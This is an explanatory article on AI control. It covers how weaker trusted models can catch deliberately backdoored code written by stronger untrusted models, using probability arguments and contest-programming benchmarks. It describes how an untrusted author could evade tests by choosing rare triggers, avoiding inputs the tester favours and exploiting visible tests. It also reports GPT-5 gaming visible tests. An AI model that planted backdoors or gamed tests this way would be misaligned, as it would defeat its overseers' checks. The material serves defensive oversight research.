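# Catching deliberately backdoored code with tests written by weaker trusted models

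## What does it mean to test for a backdoor with a weaker model?

Testing software means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing its outputs with the correct ones. Programmers mostly do this to find their own mistakes. Testing is harder when the program's author may have added a fault on purpose, and harder still when that author is an AI model more capable than the one writing the tests. AI safety researchers study this last case because people want to use the most capable models for programming before anyone can show that those models are safe to rely on.

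### Who writes and who checks

The more capable *untrusted model* writes the code, and its overseers cannot rule out that it would plant a fault in it. "Untrusted" only means that nobody has shown the model to be harmless. The weaker *trusted model*, which the overseers assume is not working against them, checks the code before anyone uses it.

A weaker model is used to check a stronger one because the alternatives have problems of their own. People could read all the code themselves, but there may be too much of it. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes future coding agents whose output could run to millions of lines, more than any one person can fully comprehend. A second copy of the untrusted model would have the skill to check the code, but it would be as suspect as the first. People usually trust the weaker model because they have used such models for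 longer and because a less able model is less able to carry out a hidden plan.

Testing for a backdoor with a weaker model is a case of *scalable oversight*, which *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) defines as the process by which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. The paper also studies a chain of supervision, in which trusted models oversee a stronger untrusted model, which then serves as the trusted model for the next step. It treats oversight as a game between players of unequal strength and measures the gap in Elo points, the scale used to rank chess players. For a game called Backdoor Code, it estimates that the chain succeeds 10.0% of the time when the gap in general ability is 400 points, and less often when the supervised systems are stronger. This estimate comes from a theory fitted to one artificial game, so it doesn't predict the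 success rate in any real deployment, but it does suggest that the weaker party is at a large disadvantage.

### Planted faults and honest bugs

A *backdoor* is a deliberately planted fault that makes a program misbehave only on chosen inputs. The *trigger* is the input, or set of inputs, that activates the fault. This definition is broader than the usual one in computer security, a covert way past a login or an encryption scheme, because checking an untrusted model's code requires a wider sense.

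The idea is much older than language models. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses. Its entry *CWE-511* describes the "logic bomb" or "time bomb", code designed to disrupt a product's legitimate operation when a certain time passes or a certain logical condition is met. The entry lists the system date, counters and random number generators as typical triggers. In one case, a contractor who wrote software for Siemens made it malfunction after a set period so that the company would pay him to repair it, and two years passed before anyone found out.

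A program's code may not show whether a flaw is deliberate or accidental. In 2003, someone tried to slip a two-line change into the Linux kernel that appeared to check whether a user had administrator rights but actually granted them. It used one equals sign, which assigns a value, instead of two, which compare values, a typo that an honest programmer could also make.

Programmers often make mistakes at edge cases, such as an empty list or the largest permitted number, and testers have learned to look there. But the author of a backdoor chooses where to put it, and an author who knows where testers look has good reason to put it somewhere else.

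### A function that adds up a list

Suppose a function takes a non-empty list of integers, each from 0 to 999,999, and returns the remainder when their sum is divided by 1,000,000. The correct version takes one line of code. The backdoored version does the same calculation but adds 1 to the result when the first integer in the list is a fixed number, say 418,207.

For the list [418207, 600000], the sum is 1,018,207 and the correct answer is 18,207, but the backdoored function returns 18,208. For [418206, 600000], it correctly returns 18,206. Any list that begins with 418,207 triggers the backdoor. There are many such lists, but 418,207 is only one of a million possible first elements.

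This is a toy example, since an answer that is off by one harms nobody and a competent reader would notice the strange condition at once. It is still useful because nobody can dispute what the right answer is or which inputs trigger the fault.

### What a test has to get right

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of research on language models that write or judge tests, divides a test into four parts: an input, the program under test, the program's output, and the *oracle*, which decides whether the output is correct. The untrusted model supplies the program, and running it produces the output. The trusted model must provide the input and the oracle, so *test* below means an input together with a way to judge the program's output on it.

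An oracle can be anything from a stated answer ("18,207") to a second program. Benchmarks, the standard problem sets researchers use to compare models, often include a *reference solution*, a program known to be correct, which serves as the oracle. In practice, overseers usually have no reference solution, because if they already had a correct program, they would not need the untrusted model to write one.

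To catch the backdoor, a test must meet three requirements:

1. The input is valid, meaning that the problem statement permits it.
2. The input hits the trigger.
3. The oracle recognises the wrong answer as wrong.

A test that fails on any one of them loses the backdoor, however well it does on the other two.

A test input must be valid for a wrong-looking output to prove anything. The list [418207, -3] starts with the number that triggers the backdoor, and the function returns 418,205 although the numbers add up to 418,204. But the problem doesn't allow negative numbers, so it defines no correct answer for this list. Programming contest organizers guard against such inputs with a *validator*, which *CodeContests+* (2025) describes as a program that determines whether an input satisfies all the constraints of the problem. A validator would reject this list and so remove the only sign of the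 backdoor.

Tests still need a validator, because correct programs can behave differently on inputs that break the rules, and the tests may then fail clean code. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that, for 35 of 122 contest problems checked, some solutions that the dataset marks as correct failed the stored tests. One cause was malformed inputs, such as a zero where the problem statement specifies a positive integer. People make such mistakes too. *CodeContests+* also reports that a problem setter's error put an incorrect test case into the 2007 world finals of the main university programming contest.

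A test with the valid input [418206, 600000] is useless even with a perfect oracle, because the function returns the correct answer. The input misses the trigger by only one, but the tester can't see that from the output, so the test is no better than one that misses by half a million.

Testing textbooks break this step into four conditions, which *ChatGPT and Software Testing Education* (2023) sets out as the RIPR scheme. The test must reach the defective line (reachability), running that line must put the program into an incorrect internal state (infection), the incorrect state must spread to the end of the run (propagation), and the tester must be able to observe the part that is wrong (revealability). In the summing function, the first three conditions all hold when a list begins with 418,207, and none holds otherwise. In a larger program, a test can meet one condition but fail the next,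 for instance when a later step overwrites the corrupted value.

Revealability depends on the oracle. Suppose the trusted model does try [418207, 600000], but its oracle only checks that the answer lies between 0 and 999,999. The wrong answer, 18,208, lies in that range, so the test passes. The test also passes if the trusted model runs the function and records its output as the expected answer. Mughal and Bilal point out that an oracle of this second kind catches later changes to a program but not a bug that is already in it. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) describes a subtler case, in which most of a program's final state is wrong but the oracle checks only the part that is still right. The right answer is easy to work out for a sum but hard for most real programs, a difficulty that testers call the *oracle problem*.

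Much the same three requirements arose separately in competitive programming, where some contest sites let a participant "hack" a rival's program by submitting an input that breaks it. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) automated this with a language model and counted a hack as successful only if the input satisfied every constraint of the problem, a verified standard solution handled it correctly, and the target program failed on it. The model proposes only the input and the standard solution supplies the expected output, whereas a trusted model with no reference solution has to produce both.

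### What stored tests leave out

Research on model-written code relies heavily on programming puzzles that come with tests. One well-known collection is APPS, which Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* and assembled from websites where programmers share problems. It holds 10,000 problems, 131,777 tests and 232,421 solutions by human programmers. The problems range from introductory exercises, such as returning the running sum of a list of integers (similar to the summing function above), to those of the hardest student competitions. To score a model, the benchmark runs its program on stored inputs and compares the results with the stored answers. Problems in the evaluation half of the dataset have 21.2 tests on average, though some have only two.

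A program can pass all its tests and still be wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues checked by hand how often this happened on the problems with the fewest tests. One of their models, GPT-Neo, wrote programs that passed the tests for 12 of the two-test problems, but 8 of those 12 programs were wrong. Of the 6 programs that passed on three-test problems, 1 was wrong. They still judged the noise to be small, because the model had failed to solve 886 two-test problems and only 8 of its failures, less than 1%, had passed the tests.

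Both ways of counting are correct, but they suit different purposes. Someone ranking models cares how often a failure gets counted as a success, and under 1% is tolerable. An overseer deciding whether to use a program that has already passed needs the other figure, 8 out of 12. The sample is tiny and the model is very old, but the gap between the two figures matters more when the author is untrusted, because a capable author with something to hide will make sure its program passes.

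Wrong programs can pass even when a problem has more than two tests. For *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), researchers at DeepMind examined one passing program for each of 50 APPS problems that a small model had apparently solved, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. They found that 60% of the programs were wrong. With thousands of attempts, some wrong programs pass the stored tests by luck. The same kind of inspection gave 62% on their own dataset, CodeContests, and they cut that to 4% by generating many more tests and dropping problems with too few. So extra tests do catch many ordinary mistakes. Even large contest sites could use more of them. *Codehacks* (2025) describes a study of 541,552 accepted solutions to 939 problems, in which additional random tests exposed wrong programs for 43.1% of the problems.

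Dijkstra gave the underlying reason in *Structured programming*, a working paper of August 1969. He wrote that testing can be used to "show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...", because there are far too many possible inputs to test them all. For the summing function, there are a trillion possible lists of two elements, and a computer running a million tests a second would need eleven and a half days to try them all. Lists of three elements would take more than 30,000 years.

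All the wrong programs in these studies had accidental bugs, not ones designed to get past a test. The backdoored summing function would pass 21 stored tests, or even 200, unless one of them used a list that began with 418,207.

### Testing, reading and rewriting

The trusted model therefore has to do some checking of its own, and it can go about it in three ways.

The trusted model can write new tests. It writes a *blind test* from the problem statement alone, and an *aimed test* after reading the code, to break that particular program. Nothing in the statement of the summing problem would lead a blind test to 418,207, but the number is visible in the code. Writing an aimed test takes skill, however. Shi and colleagues remark that constructing an input that breaks a given program is often no easier than solving the original problem, which the trusted model may be unable to do.

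The weaker model can also act as a *code-reading monitor*, which reads a program without running it and reports how suspicious it looks. It needs no valid input and no oracle, but it has to recognize that a condition doesn't belong in the program. Reading and testing can also be combined. For logic bombs, MITRE recommends running live tests, measuring which parts of the code they never execute, and inspecting those parts closely.

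The trusted model can also rewrite suspicious code before anyone uses it, an approach called *trusted editing*. This may remove a backdoor that nobody has found.

A check's *detection rate* is the share of backdoored programs it flags, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of clean programs it flags. Judging a check requires both rates, because a check that flagged every program would have a perfect detection rate but leave the overseers with no usable code.

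## How likely is a test to hit a trigger chosen to be rare?

Even with a perfect oracle, the trusted model's blind tests for the backdoored summing function will miss the backdoor unless one of the test lists happens to begin with 418,207.

### The odds for random tests

Call p the chance that a single test hits the trigger. If the tester picks the first integer of each list uniformly at random from the million permitted values, p is one in a million. A single test misses with probability 1 − p. Provided the tests are independent, meaning that one pick has no influence on the next, all n of them miss with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one hits is therefore

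1 − (1 − p)^n

The textbook *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) gives the example of a fault that appears in 10% of runs. Five runs all pass with probability 0.9^5, or 59%, so the tester has a 41% chance of seeing the fault. For the summing function, 100 random tests have a 0.01% chance of exposing the fault.

A run of n tests has a 95% chance of a hit when (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3 and, when p is small, the denominator is about −p, so n is about 3/p. For the summing function, that means about 3 million tests. A million tests would miss the trigger 37% of the time, because random picks repeat some of the million values and skip others.

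The table applies the same formulas to other faults. A 32-bit integer, a common size in computers, has about 4.3 billion possible values.

| The program misbehaves on | p | Chance that 100 random tests hit | Tests for a 95% chance | Time at a million tests a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one input in twenty | 5% | 99.4% | 59 | under a second |
| one value of the first integer | 1 in a million | 0.01% | 3 million | 3 seconds |
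| one value of a 32-bit number | 1 in 4.3 billion | 0.000002% | 13 billion | 3.6 hours |
| one combination of the first two integers | 1 in a trillion | 0.00000001% | 3 trillion | 35 days |

The last column makes testing look more practical than it usually is. A computer can run a million tests a second on a function that adds up a short list, but few real programs are that fast. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also point out that the tester must determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes much longer than running the program. A trusted model that writes out inputs and answers one by one will produce only hundreds of tests. The author of the backdoor also sets p, and in the last row of the table, adding one more condition to the code multiplies the tester's work by a million.

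*Is Parallel Programming Hard* concludes that testers need to make their tests faster and failures more probable. Blind testers can only make their tests faster, because making failures more probable takes some knowledge of where the fault might be. Aimed tests and automated search through the code are attempts to get that knowledge.

Accidental bugs are usually far easier to hit than a trigger chosen to be rare. Butler and Finelli reproduce data from an earlier experiment that tracked six successive versions of a program as its bugs were removed one at a time. The chance that a single input caused a failure fell from 98% in the first version to about 0.08% in the last. A tester would need about 1,300 random inputs on average to see a failure in the last version, compared with a million for the summing function. Testing finds common faults first, so having found many bugs is weak evidence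 that a tester will find a rare one.

Butler and Finelli of NASA considered systems such as flight control, which might be required to have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. They calculated that one copy of such a system would have to be tested for more than a million years, on average, before it failed once. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". Neither conclusion depends on the programmer hiding anything.

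### What passed tests do show

The formula also implies that if n independent tests all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate for inputs picked in the same way is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and it is a good approximation once n is above 30 or so. By this rule, showing that the failure rate is below 3% takes about 100 passed tests, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million.

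Drug companies use the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that a drug may still cause a side effect that did not appear in a trial, and that the rule can suggest unobserved effects are more frequent than they are. Both warnings follow from 3/n being an upper bound on the frequency, not an estimate of it.

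How much passed tests should reassure an overseer depends on how many inputs trigger the flaw. Suppose one program in ten has a bug that affects 5% of inputs. A program that passes 100 random tests then has less than a 0.1% chance of containing that bug. If one program in ten instead has a backdoor like the one in the summing function, passing the same 100 tests lowers the chance that a program is backdoored only from 10% to 9.9991%.

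The rule also applies only to inputs "picked in the same way" as the test inputs. If someone who knows the trigger can feed inputs to the finished program, the failure rate on random inputs is irrelevant, because that person won't pick at random. Date triggers break the assumption that tests are independent. Ten million tests run in one afternoon all share the same date, so they count as a single test for a date trigger.

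The same problem arises in *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes and other signs of trouble. Researchers have argued about what to conclude when a long run finds nothing. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) cites an argument by Hamlet and Taylor that no run, however long, justifies any confidence that no vulnerability exists. Böhme is more hopeful and borrows an approach from ecology. He treats a program's different behaviours as species and the test inputs as animals caught in a survey. An ecologist who keeps catching new species knows that many remain unseen, but can suspect that the list is nearly complete once every catch is familiar. Böhme hypothesises that the rare behaviours already found explain the ones still undiscovered. He tested this by fuzzing six open-source programs for a combined 8.2 months, and the estimates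 had reasonably low bias.

*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) questions whether methods from ecology can be used to estimate undiscovered vulnerabilities. Biologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by taking two samples and counting how many fish they catch twice. But it isn't obvious when two crashes come from the same vulnerability, and the two samples aren't independent in the way the statistics require. The paper concludes that fuzzing gives little to no evidence about what remains undiscovered.

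Böhme's results suggest that this is too pessimistic for ordinary bugs, but they don't carry over to planted faults. The summing function has a 90% chance of returning only correct sums on 100,000 random lists. If it does, an estimate like Böhme's would correctly put the chance that the next random list shows anything new at close to zero, but would wrongly suggest that there is nothing left to find. Ordinary programs tend to have behaviours of every degree of rarity, so the uncommon ones hint at the very rare ones. A backdoor can be very rare without the program having any uncommon behaviours that hint at it.

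### When the author picks the trigger

Accidental faults are also easier to find because of how the inputs that trigger them are distributed. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) describes a fault by its failure rate, the share of all possible inputs that cause a failure, and its failure pattern, which is whether those inputs form a block, a strip or scattered points when plotted. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) reports that, in studies of real programs, these inputs often clustered in contiguous regions. Adaptive random testing exploits this by spreading tests out, on the reasoning that the neighbours of an input that passed will probably pass too. That reasoning doesn't help with the summing function, because the tester learns no more from an input close to the trigger than from one far from it.

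Suppose the author draws the trigger at random from N equally suitable inputs and keeps it secret. If the tester tries n of those inputs, the chance of hitting the trigger is n/N however the tester chooses them, because each input is equally likely to be the trigger. Adapting to earlier results doesn't help, because every output is correct until a test hits the trigger, so the tester learns only that the inputs tried so far are not the trigger.

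The summing function has a million possible first integers, so 100 lists with different first integers have exactly a 0.01% chance of hitting the trigger, which is practically the same as before. Avoiding repeats makes a noticeable difference only at a very large scale, where it cuts the number of tests needed for a 95% chance from 3 million to 950,000.

The same argument applies to the tester, who can pick n different inputs at random and hit the trigger with probability n/N wherever the author has put it. If both sides play well, the chance of a hit is therefore n/N, and the author can lower it only when the tester departs from random picks. For example, an author who knows that the tester likes small numbers and round numbers can put the trigger elsewhere, which lowers the chance of a hit, possibly to zero. If the author can see the tests, the chance certainly falls to zero. *ImpossibleBench*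 (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found that GPT-5 exploited visible tests to pass 76% of a set of programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, and that hiding the tests cut such successes to near zero. Overseers should therefore hide their tests from the code's author.

If nobody is going to supply the trigger on purpose, making it rarer also makes the backdoor less likely to fire in use. This may matter little to the backdoor's author, because programs usually get far more use than testing. Suppose users run a program ten million times on inputs much like the test inputs. A one-in-a-million trigger has about a 0.01% chance of showing up in 100 tests, but it would fire about ten times in use.

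### Which inputs do models pick?

This makes the trusted model's habits important, and language models are bad at picking at random. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's gpt-4o 200 times for a uniform random integer from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls. Models from five other families also picked particular numbers too often (73, 47, 53, 42 and 1). Training models to follow instructions seems to make this worse. In all three families where the researchers could compare the two, the instruction-tuned models were further from the requested distributions than the base models.

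Suppose the trusted model picks the first integer of each list with the same bias. If 78 of its 100 lists begin with the same number, it has tried at most 23 different values, and its chance of hitting a randomly placed trigger drops from 100 in a million to 23 in a million or less. The chance is even lower if the backdoor's author knows which numbers the model favours and avoids them.

Asking the model for a random string and using that as a seed doesn't solve the problem. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every model tested used some of the 95 printable characters, such as # and @, clearly more often than others in such strings. Findings differ on whether reasoning helps. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) finds that sufficiently powerful models can produce fairly random numbers by working through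 the steps of a random number generator, or by using tools. Jang and colleagues found that walking gpt-4o through a sampling algorithm barely helped, because the "random" number it started from was biased. The trusted model is assumed to be the weaker one, so the gpt-4o result is probably the better guide to its behaviour.

Test inputs that models write directly also tend to be small and simple. *rStar-Coder* (2025), a Microsoft project to build training data from contest problems, reports that naive prompting gives "random and overly simple inputs". *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) likewise describes directly written inputs as typically small, but its prompt told the model to imitate the samples in the problem statement, which are usually small.

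It is less clear whether models also cluster on boundary values. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, had four models, including GPT-5.4, write 14,320 tests for 895 complex Java functions. Although the models could see the code, the tests that ran properly covered negative numbers in only 23.8% of the cases where they applied, missing values in 34.8% and empty lists or strings in 38.8%. Those figures may be somewhat low, because the analysis couldn't determine the value of 29.3% of the inputs, but they don't suggest a strong preference for edge cases. The tests covered values mentioned in the code far more often. Where a function compared its input with a fixed piece of text, that text appeared in the tests in 59% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt.

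So the models seem to prefer ordinary inputs and values they can see, and they test extremes when something prompts them to, often the instructions. *AutoCode* (2025), a system that sets programming contest problems, has a model generate every possible small input, then random and extreme inputs, then inputs designed to make slow programs run out of time. This is a sensible way to catch weak contest solutions, but only the random inputs have any chance of including 418,207.

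A simple remedy is to have the model write a program that generates inputs with the computer's random number generator, which isn't biased toward 42, instead of picking the numbers itself. *rStar-Coder* used GPT-4o to write such a generator and a validator for each problem, then ran the generators at sizes from 1 to 100,000. *HarnessLLM* (2025) found that inputs made this way were more diverse than hard-coded ones. This restores the odds in the table, provided the model sets the ranges correctly. A generator that draws integers from 1 to 1,000 will never produce 418,207.

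### Scores from artificial faults

An overseer might want to measure how good a set of tests is before relying on it, and could do so with *fault seeding*, a method programmers used in the 1970s. Someone plants known faults in a program and counts how many the testers find. If the testers find 80 of 100 planted faults, along with 20 that nobody planted, then they have presumably found about 80% of the natural faults too, so the program had about 25 natural faults and about 5 remain.

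*Mutation testing* automates the planting with a tool that makes many copies of the program, called *mutants*, each with one small change, such as a minus sign in place of a plus sign. A test "kills" a mutant if it passes on the original program but fails on the mutant, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) argues that mutation testing gives the best available estimate of the defects left in a program after testing. It cites evidence that the artificial faults resemble real bugs and that programs whose tests score higher have fewer bugs later.

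Both methods assume that unknown faults are roughly as easy to find as seeded ones. Mutation testing also assumes that competent programmers write nearly correct code, so their mistakes resemble small slips, and that tests which catch small slips also catch most larger faults. Someone who plants a backdoor may be competent too, but they create the fault deliberately and can choose how rarely it is triggered.

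By the formula for random tests, 100 tests will find about 99 of every 100 planted faults if each fault affects 5% of inputs. The same tests have a 0.01% chance of finding the backdoor in the summing function. The 99% score is accurate only for faults that affect 5% of inputs.

Mutation scores can be misleading even for honest code. Shi, Luo and colleagues compared PIT, a standard mutation tool for Java, with their own tool, which plants a fault in each part of the code that a test ought to exercise. On error-handling blocks, the model-written tests scored 44.5% with PIT but 10.0% with the researchers' tool. PIT had planted faults in fewer than half of those blocks, possibly the easier ones.

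The individual mutants can be more useful than the score. Suppose a tool mutates the backdoored summing function. Some of the mutants alter the planted condition, for instance by replacing 418,207 with 418,208, adding 2 instead of 1, or deleting the condition. Ordinary tests will kill nearly all the other mutants and leave these alive. *Mutation Analysis* notes that if a mutant happens to reverse a fault, any test able to kill it would already have exposed the fault. If the tool makes 20 mutants and 3 survive, the score is a respectable 85%, but all 3 survivors are in the backdoor. In a large program, many mutants survive for reasons unrelated to a backdoor, some because the change doesn't affect what the program does. A survivor is therefore not proof of a backdoor by itself, but the trusted model can use it to decide which lines to read.

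## How often do language models find inputs that break a wrong program?

Programming contests are convenient for measuring how well models write tests, because contestants submit many wrong programs and every problem has a correct program to compare them with. Results on these programs show how a model's chances of finding a breaking input change as fewer inputs trigger the bug, and whether seeing the code helps. They don't give a detection rate for backdoors, because the bugs are honest mistakes.

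Most of these benchmarks use the correct program to check outputs, so the model only has to supply an input. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026), a study of tests written by language models, distinguishes triggering a fault from also detecting the wrong output, and these scores measure only how often a test triggers a fault. With the same inputs but no reference solution, a trusted model could detect at most as many faults, and probably fewer.

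### Blind and aimed tests on contest programs

In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025) built TestCase-Eval, a benchmark based on 500 problems that appeared in 2024 on Codeforces, a large contest site. They collected 200 wrong submissions per problem, 100,000 in all, and tested 19 models on two tasks.

In the blind task, the model sees only the problem statement and writes a set of inputs. Its score is the share of wrong programs that at least one of the inputs exposes. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, exposed 95.7% of the wrong programs with 20 inputs. In the aimed task, the model sees the problem and one wrong program, and has one attempt to write an input that breaks it. Qwen3-32B was again the best but succeeded only 43.8% of the time. Two human experts, both strong Codeforces competitors, did the same tasks on 20 of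 the problems and averaged 97.2% on the blind task and 93.3% on the aimed task.

| | One blind test | 20 blind tests | One aimed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts (20 problems) | 56.2% | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.8% | 95.7% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 92.1% | 41.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.3% | 80.0% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 79.1% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 44.4% | 88.4% | 32.3% |
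| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.2% | 73.1% | 29.0% |

The blind score of 95.7% and the aimed score of 43.8% aren't directly comparable, because the first allows 20 attempts and the second allows one. Comparing one blind test with one aimed test is fairer. Seeing the program raised the experts' score from 56.2% to 93.3%, but Qwen3-32B did slightly worse when it saw the program, as did 15 of the other 18 models. The drop may not be real, because the aimed task used a selected sample of the wrong programs, which may have been harder than average. But the experts gained 37 points on that task, while no model gained as many as 10. In 2025, then, models benefited little from reading a program they were trying to break.

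An aimed test has an advantage only if the tester can turn what it reads in the code into an input that triggers the backdoor.

The blind scores also show that some wrong programs are much harder to expose than others. Five of Qwen3-32B's tests exposed 82.3% of wrong programs, and 20 tests missed 4.3%. If each test had an independent 50.8% chance of exposing any given wrong program, five tests would have exposed 97% and 20 practically all. Many wrong programs fail on so many inputs that almost any test will expose them, but a minority fail on few inputs, as a competent author's backdoor would, and many tests miss them.

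Yang and colleagues also sorted the wrong programs into three levels of difficulty by how far each got through the official tests before failing. On the aimed task, Qwen3-32B broke 52.7% of the easy programs and 33.2% of the hard ones, while the experts' rate fell only from 95.0% to 91.8%. Qwen3-32B broke 52.2% of the programs that gave a wrong answer, the type most like the backdoored summing function, but only 21.2% of those that were too slow.

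### Do larger models write better tests?

The trusted model is assumed to be the weaker one, so it would help to know how quickly test writing deteriorates as models get weaker. In TestCase-Eval, larger models did not consistently write better tests. On the aimed task, the three general-purpose Qwen2.5 models scored 35.0% with 7 billion parameters, 32.3% with 32 billion and 29.0% with 72 billion. On the blind task with 20 inputs, the 32-billion model did best and the 72-billion model did worst. Google's Gemma 3 also did worse on the aimed task with 27 billion parameters than with 12 billion. Qwen3 improved with size, but only by 2.5 points. Most of these gaps are small enough that they could be noise, and the safest reading is that size made little difference.

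Training a model to reason at length before answering made a bigger difference. The four best models on the aimed task were all trained this way and scored between 40.2% and 43.8%, while GPT-4.1, the best of the others, scored 36.5%. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, beat Qwen2.5-72B by 12 points on the aimed task and 19 points on the blind one.

How the model writes tests can matter even more. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (Luo, Huang et al., 2025) compared 13 models and five methods on another set of contest programs. When Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote each input and its expected output directly, its valid tests exposed 18.7% of the wrong programs. When it wrote programs to generate random and edge-case inputs, its tests exposed 58.1%, almost the same as the 58.8% that the much larger DeepSeek-V3 reached by the same method. This isn't an even comparison of the methods, because only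 the generator method used a correct program to work out the expected outputs. Without a correct program, no model exposed more than about 36% of the wrong programs by any method.

A small trusted model with a good method might write blind tests nearly as well as a large one, which is mildly encouraging for overseers. But models of every size did badly at writing aimed tests.

### Programs that are wrong on few inputs

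The REFUTE benchmark, from *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025), contains 324 subtly wrong programs intended to be hard to break. Each is for a different Codeforces problem from 2024 or January 2025.

They started from 647 problems and dropped the easiest ones, as well as those that allow several correct answers or need an interactive judge. For each of the remaining 403, they picked one program that gave a wrong answer. Their first choice was a program that had passed every official test but was hacked after the contest. If there was none, they favoured programs that had passed many tests, with a small bonus if the author was highly rated.

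The benchmark excludes every program that random testing could break. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, given only the problem statement, wrote a program to generate random inputs, which ran for up to a minute. This broke 58 of the 403 candidate programs. The benchmark also excludes 21 programs with deliberately planted faults. The median remaining program had passed 17 official tests before failing.

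The model saw the problem and the wrong program, then wrote a short program that prints an input, so it could print a fixed list, build a complex input step by step or search for one. An attempt counted only if the input obeyed the problem's constraints and the wrong program's output differed from the correct one. In some runs, the model could also execute code up to ten times before answering, to see how the wrong program behaved. Where Sinha and colleagues tried two versions of the same set-up, the table gives each model's better result.

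| Model | Problems it could solve (estimate) | Programs broken by reading alone | Broken when able to run code | Broken when shown a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 48.7% | 8.9% | 8.6% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0% | 5.8% | 8.6% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.8% | 2.7% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 4.6% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | – | 2.1% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

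The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, broke about 9% of the programs, although it could solve an estimated 48.7% of the problems from scratch, based on its contest rating and the problems' difficulty. Even if that estimate is far off, o3-mini was much better at writing correct programs than at showing that other programs were wrong. The gap is much narrower for the weaker models, but only because they could solve so few problems.

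Letting the models run code helped DeepSeek-R1 and did little for the others. Giving them a correct solution hardly helped. o3-mini gained less than a point and DeepSeek-R1 did worse. This is more surprising, because a model that has both programs only has to find an input on which they disagree. The models evidently struggled for some reason other than not knowing the right answer.

A correct program was more useful when the models ran it than when they read it. Sinha and colleagues also told some models to use what they had read in the wrong program to write a random search, which would try inputs until the two programs gave different outputs. DeepSeek-V3, one of the weaker models, broke 15.1% of the programs this way, the highest score in the study. Without a correct program, the models had to write a slow, simple one for comparison, which they often got wrong, and no model exceeded 8.3%.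 Still, for 6% of the programs in the benchmark, random search was the only approach that worked for o3-mini, so an overseer would benefit from combining methods.

The programs that had passed every official test were even harder to break. On these, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 4% of the time across the different approaches, compared with about 7% over the whole benchmark (a simple average of the two models' scores).

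REFUTE's scores date from early 2025, and newer models have long since overtaken the ones it tested. The scores are still used as evidence of the gap between solving problems and breaking wrong programs. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (October 2026), a study of counterexamples in mathematics, quotes the figures of about 48% for solving and below 9% for breaking.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

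The best model tested on TestCase-Eval broke 43.8% of the wrong programs, while the best on REFUTE broke about 9%. The two studies came out within months of each other. They used different models and instructions, but the main reason for the gap is probably the choice of wrong programs. In TestCase-Eval, a single blind test from a good model exposes about half of the wrong programs. REFUTE contains no program that a minute of blind random testing could break, and it deliberately includes programs that passed all the official tests.

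Luo and colleagues give the cleanest evidence that the choice of wrong programs can have such a large effect. They changed only the set of wrong programs and kept the problems, model and method the same. Tests from Claude 4 exposed nearly 100% of all the available wrong programs, but just over 50% of a small selected set.

Luo and colleagues selected wrong programs using each one's record on the official tests, written as a row of ones for failures and zeros for passes. They threw out programs that failed more than 80% of the tests, then kept just enough of the others to represent the distinct patterns of failure. Most wrong programs in a contest repeat a few common mistakes, so a tester that finds only those mistakes gets a very high score on the full set. Picking 20 wrong programs at random for each problem didn't fix this, because a random sample contains the same common mistakes in the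 same proportions.

*On the risk of coding before testing* measures how hard a fault is to trigger as 1 minus the share of tests that the program fails. The backdoored summing function would almost certainly pass all of 100 random tests and so score 1. Models were less successful at finding failing inputs each time a change of benchmark moved the programs' scores closer to 1.

REFUTE, however, found no clear relationship between a model's success and the number of official tests a program had passed before failing, the difficulty of the problem, or the skill of the program's author. This may be partly because the number of tests passed is a crude measure of how rare the failing inputs are. A contest site runs its tests in a fixed order, often with small inputs first, so a program that gets as far as test 30 may still fail on most large inputs. REFUTE's filters had also removed the programs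 that were easiest to break, which left less variation and made a trend harder to detect. TestCase-Eval used nearly the same measure on a wider range of programs and found that models succeeded less often on programs that had passed more tests.

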